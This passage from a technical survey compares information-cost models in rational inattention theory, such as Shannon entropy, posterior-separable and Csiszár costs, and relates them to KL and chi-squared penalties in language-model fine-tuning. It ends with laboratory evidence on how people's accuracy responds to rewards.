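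A two-state example shows how much the choice of $T$ matters. A person thinks both states equally likely and earns $R$ for guessing the right one. She can acquire a signal that is right with probability $q$. With $\lambda = 1$, entropy reduction costs $\log 2 + q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)$. A natural alternative is variance reduction. With the states coded as 0 and 1, a belief $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and the signal lowers the variance by $\tfrac14 - q(1-q) = (q-\tfrac12)^2$. Multiplying this by $4\log 2 \approx 2.77$ gives a perfectly accurate signal the same cost under both measures.

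| Accuracy | Entropy: total cost | Entropy: marginal cost | Variance: total cost | Variance: marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 2.20 | 0.44 | 2.22 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 4.60 | 0.67 | 2.72 |
| 100% | 0.69 | infinite | 0.69 | 2.77 |

The marginal cost is the derivative of the total cost with respect to $q$. For entropy it is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches one. The total cost of certainty is still finite, but each further increase in accuracy costs more per unit than the last. For variance the marginal cost is $5.55\,(q-\tfrac12)$, which never exceeds 2.77.

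She increases her accuracy until its marginal cost equals $R$. At $R = 1$ she reaches 73% under entropy and 68% under variance, and at $R = 2$ she reaches 88% and 86%. At $R = 3$ she stops at 95% under entropy but becomes certain under variance. No finite reward would make her certain under entropy. The KL and chi-squared divergences differ in the same way. KL kept every option possible because its slope at zero is infinite, whereas the finite slope of chi-squared allowed options to be ruled out.

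### Two ways to restrict the prior's influence

In a posterior-separable cost, $T_\mu$ can change with the prior in any way. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2022), the published version of the paper, defines two narrower classes.

A uniformly posterior-separable cost uses a single function $T$ for every prior:

$$K(\mu, Q) = \sum_\gamma Q(\gamma)\, T(\gamma) - T(\mu).$$

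The axiom behind this class is Locally Invariant Posteriors. In the guessing task with $R = 2$ and the entropy cost, the person ends up 88% sure of one state or the other. If she starts out 70% sure of state 1 instead of 50%, she still ends up either 88% or 12% sure of it, but she now reaches 88% about three times in four. If she starts out 90% sure, she learns nothing.

The reason can be seen on a graph of the expected reward from acting on each belief, minus $T$ at that belief. The best pair of posteriors is the two points where a straight line resting on top of this curve touches it. Moving the prior between those points changes neither the curve nor the line, so the posteriors stay the same.

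An invariant posterior-separable cost makes learning depend only on uncertainty about payoffs, and the corresponding axiom is called Only Payoffs Matter. One family of costs with this property uses an f-divergence of the posterior from the prior:

$$T_\mu(\gamma) = \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\, f\!\left(\frac{\gamma(\omega)}{\mu(\omega)}\right)$$

If a signal changes the probabilities of two states by the same factor, their terms in the cost add up to the single term that the merged state would have. Distinguishing the two states would only increase the cost.

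Variance reduction can be generalised in two ways beyond two equally likely states. The uniform version uses $T(\gamma) = \sum_\omega \gamma(\omega)^2$, and the invariant version uses the chi-squared divergence. For two equally likely states they are identical, and learning the state for certain costs ½. If each state is then split in two without changing any payoffs, as the ball counts do, learning which colour has the majority still costs ½ under the invariant version but only ¼ under the uniform one, so the uniform version violates Only Payoffs Matter. The invariant version violates the other axiom because the certainty at which a person stops depends on where they start. With the scaling used in the table and $R = 2$, a person who starts at 50% stops at 86%, while one who starts at 70% stops at 80%. Caplin and colleagues prove that Shannon's is the only posterior-separable cost that satisfies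 both axioms.

Any cost in the class other than Shannon's therefore violates at least one of the axioms. Researchers who want to account for similarity give up the axiom Only Payoffs Matter.

### Making similar states harder to tell apart

Hébert and Woodford keep a single $T$ for all priors and add information about which states resemble each other. The modeller groups the states into overlapping neighbourhoods, $X_1, X_2, \dots$, each containing states that are hard to distinguish. The main assumption concerns three tests. One detects whether the state is $x$, another detects whether it is $x'$, and a third detects whether it is either of the two, without identifying which. If $x$ and $x'$ share a neighbourhood, the third test costs less than the other two combined, because it doesn't have to separate $x$ from $x'$. Otherwise, it costs the same as the other two combined.

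They also assume that the costs of overlapping neighbourhoods add up, and that a version of Invariance under Compression holds among states that belong to exactly the same neighbourhoods. Together these assumptions give

$$T(\gamma) = -\sum_i c_i\, \gamma(X_i)\, H(\gamma_i),$$

where $H$ is Shannon's entropy, $\gamma(X_i)$ is the probability of neighbourhood $X_i$, $\gamma_i$ is the belief about which of its states is the true one, and $c_i$ sets how hard those states are to separate. A single neighbourhood containing every state brings back Shannon's cost.

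In the ball example, let each pair of adjacent counts form a neighbourhood with the same constant $c$. If $y = c$, the person accepts 96% of the time when 40 balls are red and 82% of the time when 49 are. The average is still 89%, but she now makes more of her mistakes near the tie. A modeller who thinks that 49 and 51 are especially hard to tell apart can raise the constant for that pair.

When the states form a continuum along a line, the cost approaches

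$$\frac{c}{4}\int \mu(x) \sum_a \frac{P_a'(x)^2}{P_a(x)}\, dx,$$

where $P_a(x)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $x$. The sum over actions is the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how well one can tell $x$ from nearby values. A sudden jump in choice probabilities would have an infinite cost, so behaviour changes gradually even where payoffs jump. The result is an S-shaped curve like those that psychologists find when they ask people to judge tilt or brightness. Mutual information predicts a step.

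The difference between a curve and a step matters beyond perception. Economists use "global games" to study investors who each want to invest only if enough others do, and who receive private information about the economy. When that information is fixed, such games often have a single equilibrium. Hébert and Woodford discuss Ming Yang's finding that many equilibria reappear when investors choose their own information under the Shannon cost. Investors can then learn very precisely which side of a threshold the economy is on, and they can coordinate on many different thresholds. This requires them to distinguish sharply between nearly identical states, which the Fisher-information cost rules out.

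Another approach is to let the cost of information depend on the question it answers. Entropy splits into uncertainty about which group of states contains the true one and uncertainty within that group, and Shannon's cost applies the same multiplier $\lambda$ to both. The nested Shannon entropy of Bloedel and colleagues describes someone who learns which group, or nest, contains the true state and then learns about the states inside it. For the balls, we could put 49 and 51 in one nest and give 40 and 60 a nest each. If information about the nest costs $\kappa_1$ per unit and information within it costs $\kappa_2$, her log-odds of being right are $y/\kappa_1$ for the easy counts and $y/\kappa_2$ for the close ones. With $\kappa_2 = 2\kappa_1$ and $y = 3.1\kappa_1$, she is right 96% of the time for the easy counts and 82% for the close ones, just as with neighbourhoods. The results match because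 this nested cost is itself a neighbourhood cost, with one neighbourhood for all four counts and another for the close pair.

Bloedel and colleagues recommend nesting partly because it keeps more of the tractability of Shannon costs. Optimal behaviour depends on the convex conjugate of $T$, which is manageable in the nested version. They know of no simple formula for the conjugates of Hébert and Woodford's costs.

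Walker-Jones starts from the cost of questions with definite answers, such as "are most of the balls red?", and derives a multisource entropy in which some questions are harder than others. He applies it to an investor choosing between a local business and a foreign one. Each is equally likely to be worth a lot or a little, but the local one is easier to learn about, so she studies it more. Because she is more likely to notice the local business's value, she is more likely to pick it when both are worth a lot and to pick the foreign one when both are worth little. An economist who fitted an ordinary logit model to her choices would overestimate the local business's high value and underestimate its low value. Shannon's cost cannot produce this pattern, because it makes the two businesses equally hard to learn about.

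### Paying for evidence

All the costs so far describe the effort of taking in information. In *The Cost of Information*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) model the cost of producing it. They compare this cost to a newspaper publisher's expenses, whereas Sims's theory is about the reader's effort. They argue that constant marginal cost is the natural starting point for production, so a company that surveys 100 customers should pay ten times as much as one that surveys 10.

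They turn this into axioms. Two signals that carry the same information cost the same. Two independent signals cost the sum of their separate costs. A signal that works with probability one half, and otherwise reveals nothing, costs half as much as one that always works. With a continuity condition, these force the cost to be

$$C = \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, P_j),$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of signals in state $i$. The coefficient $b_{ij}$ measures how hard it is to gather evidence against state $j$ when the truth is $i$. Economists call this the log-likelihood-ratio cost.

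Shannon's cost violates the rule that the costs of independent signals add up. When two states are equally likely, a signal that is right nine times in ten costs 0.37, but a second independent signal of the same accuracy adds only 0.15, because it often repeats what the first one showed. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, the second signal costs as much as the first.

The coefficients $b_{ij}$ reflect how similar the states are. When the states are numbers, Pomatto and colleagues assume that the difficulty of telling two states apart depends only on the distance between them, and that a measurement with a given amount of normally distributed noise costs the same whatever the set of possible states. These assumptions imply that $b_{ij} = \kappa/(i-j)^2$. A unit of evidence that separates 49 red balls from 51 then costs 100 times as much as a unit that separates 40 from 60.

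Certainty has an infinite total cost here, whereas under entropy only the marginal cost becomes infinite. With two states, a signal of accuracy $q$ costs $(b_{12}+b_{21})(2q-1)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which grows without bound as $q$ approaches one. This suits a pollster, who can never be completely sure from a sample, but is much less suitable for someone who can simply open a box and look.

### Watching evidence arrive

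People often learn gradually and stop when they have seen enough. In *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, Csaba (2021) credits Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack, among others, with showing that posterior-separable costs arise naturally from this kind of learning. In earlier work, Hébert and Woodford showed that a model of sequential sampling can justify any uniformly posterior-separable cost.

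With two states and evidence that arrives as a steady noisy stream, a person's belief $p$ moves most when she is unsure. Over a short time $dt$, the change in $p$ has variance $s\,p^2(1-p)^2\,dt$, where $s$ measures the quality of the evidence. The expected value of a convex function $T(p)$ therefore rises by $\tfrac12 T''(p)\, s\, p^2(1-p)^2\, dt$. If watching costs her this much at each moment, her expected total cost is the expected rise in $T$ from the start until she stops, which is the uniformly posterior-separable formula.

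We can also work backwards from each $T$ to the cost per minute of watching that it implies. A constant cost per minute requires $T''$ to be proportional to $1/(p^2(1-p)^2)$, which gives $T(p) \propto (2p-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For equally likely states, this is the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Entropy requires a cost per minute proportional to $p(1-p)$, which falls as the person grows more confident. Variance reduction requires it to fall faster still, in proportion to $p^2(1-p)^2$, which is why a person facing that cost may find it worthwhile to keep watching until certain. Sequential learning therefore supports the class as a whole but gives no special support to Shannon's cost.

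### Can a cost depend on what the buyer already believes?

A medical laboratory charges the same for a test whether the doctor is undecided or almost sure of the diagnosis. But under Shannon's cost, a test that is right nine times in ten costs 0.37 if the two diagnoses are equally likely and only 0.017 if the doctor is already 99% sure. Any uniformly posterior-separable cost whose $T$ is continuous and finite everywhere has the same problem. As the prior approaches certainty, so do the posteriors, and the cost of any fixed experiment goes to zero. If the cost didn't depend on the prior, it would therefore have to be zero at every prior. This makes such costs hard to interpret as the physical cost of running an experiment.

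One defense of prior-dependent costs is that they represent the effort of processing information, as in Sims's theory, rather than physical costs. A result that someone already expects takes little effort to absorb. Sequential learning gives another reason for the dependence. Even if every minute of watching costs the same, a person who starts out nearly sure will usually stop sooner, so her expected total cost depends on her prior. Bloedel and colleagues add that this dependence matters only for predictions that compare different priors, since it does not affect which choices are optimal when the prior is fixed.

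These replies defend Shannon's cost as a theory of attention, not as a price list for tests. And the objection doesn't extend to every posterior-separable cost. The log-likelihood-ratio cost needs no prior at all, yet once we specify one, it takes the posterior-separable form with

$$T_\mu(\gamma) = \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\mu_i} \log\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_j}.$$

This function includes the prior only so that it cancels out of the total. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2023) cites work by Tommaso Denti and colleagues that gives general conditions under which a cost defined on beliefs can come from a cost of experiments that does not depend on the prior.

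### What separability implies for choice

Economists can't observe attention costs directly, so they infer them from choices. If they know the payoffs and record how often a person takes each action in each state, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief behind each action. Bloedel and colleagues cite Denti's 2022 paper as one of those that start from these beliefs and ask whether some function $T$ could make them optimal.

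Separability restricts choice data because it assigns a cost to each posterior separately. Moving posteriors between decision problems with the same prior leaves the total cost unchanged, provided the beliefs in each problem still average to the prior, because the same posteriors occur with the same total frequencies. If the person was choosing optimally, no such exchange can raise her total reward. Data in which an exchange would raise it therefore rule out every posterior-separable cost, whatever the shape of $T$.

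This test works only if the payoffs are known. Lipnowski and Ravid show that when they are unknown, choices from a single menu of actions reveal almost nothing about the cost, because nearly any pattern of choice is optimal for some payoffs. A cost can restrict behaviour much more across menus: for many smooth costs, a person's choices from one large menu often determine what they will choose from every smaller menu drawn from it.

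De Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, study the choice between menus before any learning takes place. They use two axioms to characterize posterior-separable costs that satisfy a mild smoothness condition. Under one of them, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, a person who is indifferent between menu $F$, menu $G$ and the menu of options they share is also indifferent between these and the two menus combined, so options that add no value separately add none together.

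Under their other axiom, Ignorance Equivalence, every menu has a single option that is worth as much as the whole menu and adds nothing when included in it. In the guessing task with $R = 2$ and the entropy cost, that option is a sure payment of 1.43. If she is offered this payment alongside the two guesses, she is indifferent between taking it without learning anything and acquiring the signal before she guesses.

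Both axioms follow from the straight line that touches the curve of net payoffs from above. The ignorance equivalent is this line treated as an option. An option is useless if its net payoff never rises above the line, so two useless options remain useless when added together, as long as both menus have the same line. The smoothness condition guarantees that there is only one such line.

### Costs that do not add up over beliefs

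Separability fails if the cost of one belief depends on what else a person learns. Lipnowski and Ravid give simple examples. One applies an increasing convex function to a posterior-separable cost, so each further unit of learning costs more than the last, as it might for someone who tires. Another takes the largest of several posterior-separable costs.

Csaba's proposal changes the divergence inside mutual information. He still compares the signals in each state with one common distribution, but replaces the KL divergence with one that Alfréd Rényi introduced, which has an adjustable order $\rho$. The resulting cost, called the information radius, is

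$$I_\rho = \frac{\rho}{\rho - 1} \log \sum_s \left( \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\, P(s \mid \omega)^\rho \right)^{1/\rho}.$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, this becomes mutual information. For other orders, the cost still depends only on payoff-relevant learning, but it is not posterior-separable because the logarithm is outside the sum over signals. At $\rho = 2$, for example, learning which of two equally likely states is true costs 0.69, and a signal that reveals the state half the time costs 0.38, or 54% as much. Under any posterior-separable cost, that signal would cost exactly half as much as learning the state.

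Csaba mainly wants to let the strength of the response to incentives vary. Under Shannon's cost, raising an action's payoff by $\lambda$ in one state multiplies its odds in that state, relative to its average odds, by the same factor whatever the stakes. He calls this an attention elasticity of one. In the guessing task at $\rho = 2$, with a cost multiplier of 1, the person is right 63% of the time at $R = 1$ and always right at $R = 2$, compared with 73% and 88% under Shannon's cost. A person facing Csaba's cost can therefore be less attentive at low stakes and more attentive at high stakes than under Shannon's cost.

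Bloedel and colleagues also mention two papers that relax the linearity axioms of Pomatto and colleagues and obtain costs based on Rényi divergences. These costs compare the signal distributions in different states directly, without a common distribution. Bloedel and colleagues' own Csiszár information keeps the common distribution but replaces the KL divergence with other f-divergences. Ui (2026) develops a one-parameter family of such costs in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*.

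## Where attention costs and f-divergence penalties coincide

Mutual information is an average KL divergence from one common distribution, so a direct way to generalize it is to keep that distribution and replace KL with another divergence. Bloedel and colleagues use this approach to build a class of attention costs called f-information. The class includes every posterior-separable cost and also Csiszár information, which leads to the same optimization problem as fine-tuning, solved once for each state of the world.

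### Measuring information against a common distribution

Let $P_\omega(s)$ be the probability of signal $s$ in state $\omega$. If the signal reveals nothing, these probabilities are the same in every state, and the more they differ, the more the signal reveals. f-information measures how far they are from a common distribution $\alpha$ over signals, and uses whichever $\alpha$ makes the total smallest:

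$$I_F(P) = \min_\alpha \sum_s \alpha(s)\, F\!\left(\frac{P_{\omega_1}(s)}{\alpha(s)}, \dots, \frac{P_{\omega_n}(s)}{\alpha(s)}\right).$$

The function $F$ takes one density ratio per state. It is convex, never negative, and zero when every ratio is one. Bloedel and colleagues call the minimizing $\alpha$ the f-mean, by analogy with the ordinary mean, which minimizes the total squared distance to a set of numbers. In this analogy, the information cost corresponds to the variance.

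A suitable choice of $F$ gives a posterior-separable cost. When $\alpha$ gives each signal its average frequency, Bayes' rule implies that a state's ratio times its prior probability is its posterior probability, so $F$ can be set to the cost of the posterior distribution. $F$ must also be infinite whenever the prior-weighted average of the ratios differs from one, so that only the average frequencies give a finite cost when used as $\alpha$.

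Csiszár information drops the infinite charge and adds up an ordinary f-divergence over states:

$$I_f(P) = \min_\alpha \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\, D_f(P_\omega \,\|\, \alpha),$$

where $\mu$ is the prior. Under the KL divergence, the best $\alpha$ is still the average frequencies, but under other divergences it usually isn't. Take two equally likely states and a signal that reveals the state half the time and otherwise reveals nothing. Its three outcomes have average frequencies of ¼, ¼ and ½, and the average chi-squared divergence from these is 0.25. That is half the cost of learning the state for certain, as posterior separability requires. The f-mean instead gives about 29% to each revealing outcome and 41% to the uninformative one, which lowers the cost to 0.23.

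With the chi-squared divergence, $\alpha(s)$ is proportional to the root mean square of $P_\omega(s)$ across states. Substituting this into the cost gives $\tfrac12(e^{I_2} - 1)$, where $I_2$ is the information radius of order 2. Robin Sibson introduced this measure in 1969, and Csaba uses it as an attention cost. The chi-squared cost increases with $I_2$, so the two costs always rank signals in the same order, although they come from different generalizations of Shannon's formula.

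### One fine-tuning problem per state

As under Shannon's cost, the agent needs only one signal per action, so $P_\omega(a)$ can stand for the probability of taking action $a$ in state $\omega$. Let $v_a(\omega)$ be the action's payoff and $\beta$ the price of information. Because the cost is itself a minimum over $\alpha$, the agent in effect chooses $\alpha$ together with her behaviour:

$$\max_\alpha \; \max_P \; \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\left[\sum_a P_\omega(a)\, v_a(\omega) - \beta\, D_f(P_\omega \,\|\, \alpha)\right].$$

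Once $\alpha$ is settled, nothing connects the states. In each one, the agent picks a distribution $p$ over actions to maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\, v_a(\omega) - \beta \sum_a \alpha(a)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(a)}{\alpha(a)}\right).$$

This is the fine-tuning objective, with the state as the prompt, actions as responses, payoffs as rewards and $\alpha$ as the reference policy. The solution is therefore the one for fine-tuning:

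$$P_\omega(a) = \alpha(a)\,(f^*)'\!\left(\frac{v_a(\omega) - \lambda_\omega}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda_\omega$ makes the probabilities in state $\omega$ sum to one. Bloedel and colleagues derive both formulas but relate them to economic models of choice. They don't mention fine-tuning, so the match is an inference from comparing the two objectives.

Calculations about rare responses can therefore also be used to predict people's choices. Suppose a person earns a reward for guessing which of ten equally likely states is true. By symmetry, $\alpha$ gives each guess a probability of 1 in 10, so the correct guess corresponds to a response that the reference policy produces one time in ten. To be right half the time, she needs a reward advantage of $2.2\beta$ under the KL divergence and $4.4\beta$ under the chi-squared, the same as that response needs to be produced half the time.

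Bloedel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for tasks in which a fixed share $\gamma$ of the available bets wins in every state. If the person wins with probability $\rho$, the reward that makes this optimal is

$$\beta\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\gamma}\right) - f'\!\left(\frac{1-\rho}{1-\gamma}\right)\right].$$

The reward splits into one term for winning bets and another for losing bets. An experiment that varied both reward and difficulty could test for this split.

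### A default that the agent chooses

The main difference from fine-tuning is that the agent chooses $\alpha$. A small increase in $\alpha(a)$ changes the penalized payoff in a given state by $\beta\,(t f'(t) - f(t))$ per unit of increase, where $t$ is the action's density ratio in that state. At an optimum, the average of this quantity over states must be the same for every action with positive weight, and no higher for any other action.

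Under the KL divergence, $t f'(t) - f(t)$ equals $t$, so the average ratio must be the same for every action in use. That common value has to be one, so $\alpha$ equals the average frequencies. Under the chi-squared divergence, the average of $t^2$ must instead be the same for every action in use.

In the earlier example, a traveller chooses between the bus and a train worth 0.6, with $\beta = 0.5$. Under the chi-squared cost, she takes the bus 48% of the time when it is fast and 5% when it is slow, or about 27% on average, but her default gives the bus a probability of 31%. The default is higher than the average because it is based on a root mean square, which gives more weight to actions whose use varies proportionally more between states.

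Because the traveller chooses her default, a change in one state also affects her behaviour in the others. Suppose the fast bus rises in value from 1 to 1.2, while the slow bus and the train stay the same. Under Shannon's cost, her default probability of taking the bus rises from 31% to 50%, and she takes it on 23% of slow days, up from 12%. If her default had stayed at 31%, as a reference policy would, her behaviour on slow days would not have changed.

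An optimal $\alpha$ gives no weight to an action that is worse than another in every state. But a reference policy may put weight on responses that nobody would want, and under a KL penalty the fine-tuned model keeps some of that weight.

The agent's default is also easier to find under the chi-squared cost than under Shannon's. When $\beta$ exceeds the range of payoffs, Bloedel and colleagues show that the default $\alpha$ maximizes the expected payoff plus $1/(4\beta)$ times the average squared distance between two actions drawn from $\alpha$, where distance measures how much the actions' payoffs differ across states. The second term rewards her for keeping actions that do well in different states, because information is useful only when the best action varies.

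Economists have also studied the problem with a fixed $\alpha$. Bloedel and colleagues cite Mattsson and Weibull (2002), who use the KL divergence and interpret $\alpha$ as a person's default choice rule. They also cite Chambers and colleagues (2025), who use the chi-squared divergence in their weighted linear model and interpret $\alpha$ as how strongly each option attracts attention. The chi-squared rule for fine-tuning, $1 + (r - \bar r)/\beta$ times the reference probability, has the same form as that model. Under both interpretations, $\alpha$ describes attention that people give automatically, before any deliberate choice about what to learn.

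### A cost of information or a cost of deviating

A cost of information should not fall when a person learns more. Under the statistician David Blackwell's standard ordering, one experiment is at least as informative as another if garbling its results can reproduce the other's. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) defines rational inattention as requiring both a flexible choice of experiments and a cost that respects this ordering.

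f-information meets this requirement. When two signals merge into one, the new density ratios are weighted averages of the old ones, and a convex function is never larger at an average than the average of its values. Choosing a new $\alpha$ can only lower the cost further.

A penalty with a fixed $\alpha$ generally fails the requirement, because it measures how far behaviour departs from the default and so can penalize behaviour that uses no information. Suppose the traveller's default is fixed at 31% on the bus. If she takes the bus every day, whether it is fast or slow, she has learned nothing, but her KL penalty is $1.18\beta$. The penalty for the plan that distinguishes fast days from slow ones is only $0.09\beta$.

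For fine-tuning, that is arguably what developers want, although the economists don't discuss this case. Suppose training teaches a model to end every answer with the same compliment to the user. The habit doesn't depend on the prompt, so it conveys no information about it, but a divergence from a fixed reference policy still penalizes it. If $\alpha$ could adjust to the model's average behaviour, the habit would incur no penalty.

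In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) study a related family of costs that replaces Shannon entropy with generalized entropies of the choice probabilities. They show that the resulting behaviour matches random-utility models, including probit and nested logit, in which a person adds random noise to each payoff and chooses the option with the highest total. Bloedel and colleagues call this cost Bregman information because it uses Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent. They credit Cheng and Kim (2025) with showing that it need not respect Blackwell's order.

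The nested logit model groups actions that are close substitutes, such as a red bus and a blue bus. Its cost is a weighted sum of the state's mutual information with the exact action and its mutual information with the action's group. Suppose each weight is one half and two states are equally likely. Taking the red bus in one state and the blue bus in the other costs 0.35, while taking the red bus in one and a train in the other costs 0.69. Both plans require knowing the state for certain, so a cost of information would have to be the same for both. Nested Shannon entropy avoids this problem by grouping states instead of actions.

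### Why the two families meet only at Shannon's cost

Chi-squared costs illustrate how close the two economic families are. The posterior-separable version measures divergence from the average frequencies, while the Csiszár version measures it from the best common distribution. The two versions might still predict the same behaviour.

Proposition 1 of Bloedel and colleagues rules this out for smooth costs. Suppose there are at least three states and $f$ has three continuous derivatives for $t > 0$, with $f'' > 0$ and $f'(t)$ tending to $-\infty$ as $t$ falls to zero. If, for every decision problem, some posterior-separable cost gives the same optimal choices as the Csiszár cost, then the Csiszár cost must be a multiple of mutual information, even if the posterior-separable cost differs from problem to problem.

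The proof bounds the number of actions a person needs by counting equations. Suppose we hold the density ratios fixed and look for weights $\alpha$ that make the choice rule valid. The choice probabilities must sum to one in each of the $n$ states, and the weights must also sum to one, which gives $n + 1$ linear equations. If more actions are in use than there are equations, we can shift weight among them without breaking any equation until one action drops out. Under a posterior-separable cost, the equation for the weights follows from the other $n$, because each action's ratios already average to one. So there is always an optimal plan with at most $n$ actions, whereas for f-information in general the limit is $n + 1$.

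The remaining step is to find a problem in which a person needs the extra action. With three states, the construction uses two specialist actions, a generalist action and a fourth action. Each specialist does well in one of the first two states, and the generalist has a middling payoff in both. These three actions have the same payoff in the third state. The fourth has a higher payoff in the first two states and a lower one in the third.

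Under the KL divergence, the value of putting weight on an action is its average density ratio. If the specialists and the generalist are equally worthwhile, an equal mix of specialists has the same ratios as the generalist in every state. The mix and the generalist can therefore replace each other, so three actions are enough.

Under the mixed chi-squared divergence, the value of putting weight on an action is the average of $\tfrac12 t^2 + t$, apart from a constant, where $t$ is the action's ratio in each state. Suppose each specialist has a ratio of 1.4 in its good state and 0.2 in its bad one. An equal mix of the two then has a ratio of 0.8 in each of the first two states. The generalist must have a ratio of 0.90 to be equally worthwhile. Because 0.90 is more than 0.8, moving weight from the specialists to the generalist would make the probabilities in those states sum to more than one.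 The weights are therefore unique, and the person uses all four actions. Bloedel and colleagues show how to build such a problem for any smooth $f$ other than a multiple of KL.

These limits don't carry over to fine-tuning. They depend on the agent being free to move weight between actions in $\alpha$. In fine-tuning, the developer fixes the reference policy, and the optimal policy can use as many responses as the reference supports.

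Another test separates mutual information from the other smooth Csiszár costs. Suppose two actions each have the same payoff in one state as in another. Under Shannon's cost, the odds of choosing one action over the other are also the same in both states. Bloedel and colleagues prove that, with at least five states, no other smooth Csiszár cost guarantees this, because $\lambda_\omega$ depends on the payoffs of all the actions.

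Fine-tuned policies behave similarly. In the earlier example, a prompt has a common, an uncommon and a rare response, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta = 1$, fine-tuning with the chi-squared penalty multiplies the odds of the uncommon response against the common one by 2.14. If the rare response's reward is raised to 10, the factor becomes 2.23. With the KL penalty, it is 2.72 in both cases.

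### The barrier at zero

The requirement that $f'(t)$ fall to $-\infty$ as $t$ approaches zero is what economists call an Inada condition. It is the same as the condition $f'(0) = -\infty$, which in fine-tuning ensures that every response in the reference policy's support keeps positive probability. In rational inattention, if a person never takes an action in some state, then seeing her take it rules out that state. Bloedel and colleagues therefore describe the condition as an infinite marginal cost of conclusive evidence.

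The chi-squared divergence doesn't meet this condition, so Proposition 1 doesn't cover it. If the traveller's train is worth 0.75, she never takes the bus under Shannon's cost. Under the chi-squared cost, she takes it 13% of the time when it is fast and never when it is slow.

In fine-tuning, the barrier also lets us work out differences in reward from the policy. Economists instead know the payoffs and want to find $f$. Bloedel and colleagues show that, when the barrier holds, a person's accuracy at every reward and level of difficulty identifies $f$ completely.

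Their theory also requires $f$ to grow faster than any straight line, which means that $f'(\infty)$ is infinite. This requirement has a counterpart in fine-tuning, where it excludes the forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences because they let a policy produce responses that have zero probability under the reference policy.

### Two ways to mix KL with chi-squared

Huang and colleagues gave the chi-squared penalty a barrier by adding the KL divergence to it. Bloedel and colleagues also combine the two, but they average the convex conjugates instead of the divergences. Let $s$ be the reward in units of $\beta$, measured from the level at which the density ratio is one, and give KL a weight of $\varepsilon$. Averaging the divergences means that the ratio $t$ has to solve

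$$(1-\varepsilon)(t - 1) + \varepsilon \log t = s.$$

Averaging the conjugates gives the ratio directly:

$$t = (1-\varepsilon)\max\{0,\, 1+s\} + \varepsilon\, e^s.$$

Both versions keep every ratio positive, but they respond very differently to high rewards. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the density ratios are as follows.

| Reward $s$ | Averaged divergences | Averaged conjugates |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | $2 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.0007 |
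| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 2,200 |

When the divergences are averaged, a large ratio incurs both penalties, and the chi-squared part grows faster, so the response to high rewards is close to linear. Averaging the conjugates amounts to splitting the ratio into two parts, one for each penalty, so that the total penalty is as small as possible. KL penalizes large ratios less, so most of the increase in the ratio goes to the KL part. At $s = 5$, the KL part has a weight of only a tenth but accounts for about 15 of the total ratio of 20.

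The economists chose to average conjugates because this keeps the conjugate simple and strictly increasing, as their choice rule requires, and they make no claim about faulty rewards. In fine-tuning, averaging conjugates would preserve low-scoring responses better than averaging divergences with the same KL weight, but it would lose most of the protection against overrated rare responses. If rewards span a range of $10\beta$, density ratios are at most 11.8 with averaged divergences and at most 2,200 with averaged conjugates, compared with a limit ten times higher than the latter under KL alone.

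## Laboratory tests of attention costs

Each of these costs predicts how often people make mistakes and how much a larger reward reduces them. Most of the evidence here comes from versions of one task. A screen shows 100 balls, some red and some blue. The subject knows which numbers of red balls are possible and how likely each one is, and picks an option whose payoff depends on the true number. There is no time limit, so anyone willing to count carefully could be right every time. Mistakes therefore suggest how much effort people think the reward is worth.

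### A weak response to rewards

In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean (2013) offered subjects a prize of $2, $10, $20 or $30 for identifying which of two equally likely states had occurred. Each subject answered 50 questions at each prize level. In the easier version, 41 subjects had to decide whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. In the harder version, 46 subjects had to decide whether there were 49 or 51.

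Under Shannon's cost, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the prize divided by $\lambda$, the cost per unit of information, so accuracy at every prize should imply the same $\lambda$. People were more accurate for larger prizes, but by less than the model predicts, so the implied $\lambda$ rose with the prize. It differed significantly between every pair of the four prizes in the easier version, and between every pair except $20 and $30 in the harder one.

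Risk aversion could explain part of this, because a $30 prize may be worth less than fifteen times as much as a $2 prize. Caplin and Dean therefore estimated each person's utility function from separate choices between lotteries. Of the 50 subjects whose data allowed a precise estimate, 17 showed a significant rise in $\lambda$ between $2 and $30 if utility was linear in money. After the correction for risk aversion, 13 still did, and two showed a significant fall.

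Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, avoided the problem by paying in points, each worth a 1% chance of a fixed prize. Under expected utility theory, utility is linear in the probability of winning, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Their working paper reports four experiments, and the published version (2023) reaches the same main conclusions. In the experiment on incentives, 52 subjects had to tell whether there were 49 or 51 red balls for 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize, again with 50 questions at each level. The last two columns below are calculated from the parameters Dean and Neligh fitted to these data.

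| Reward | Observed accuracy | Shannon entropy | Generalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67% | 52% | 67% |
| 40 points | 71% | 64% | 72% |
| 70 points | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 95 points | 75% | 79% | 74% |

Under Shannon's cost, raising accuracy from 67% to 75% should require a reward 1.55 times as large, but in the experiment it required one 19 times as large.

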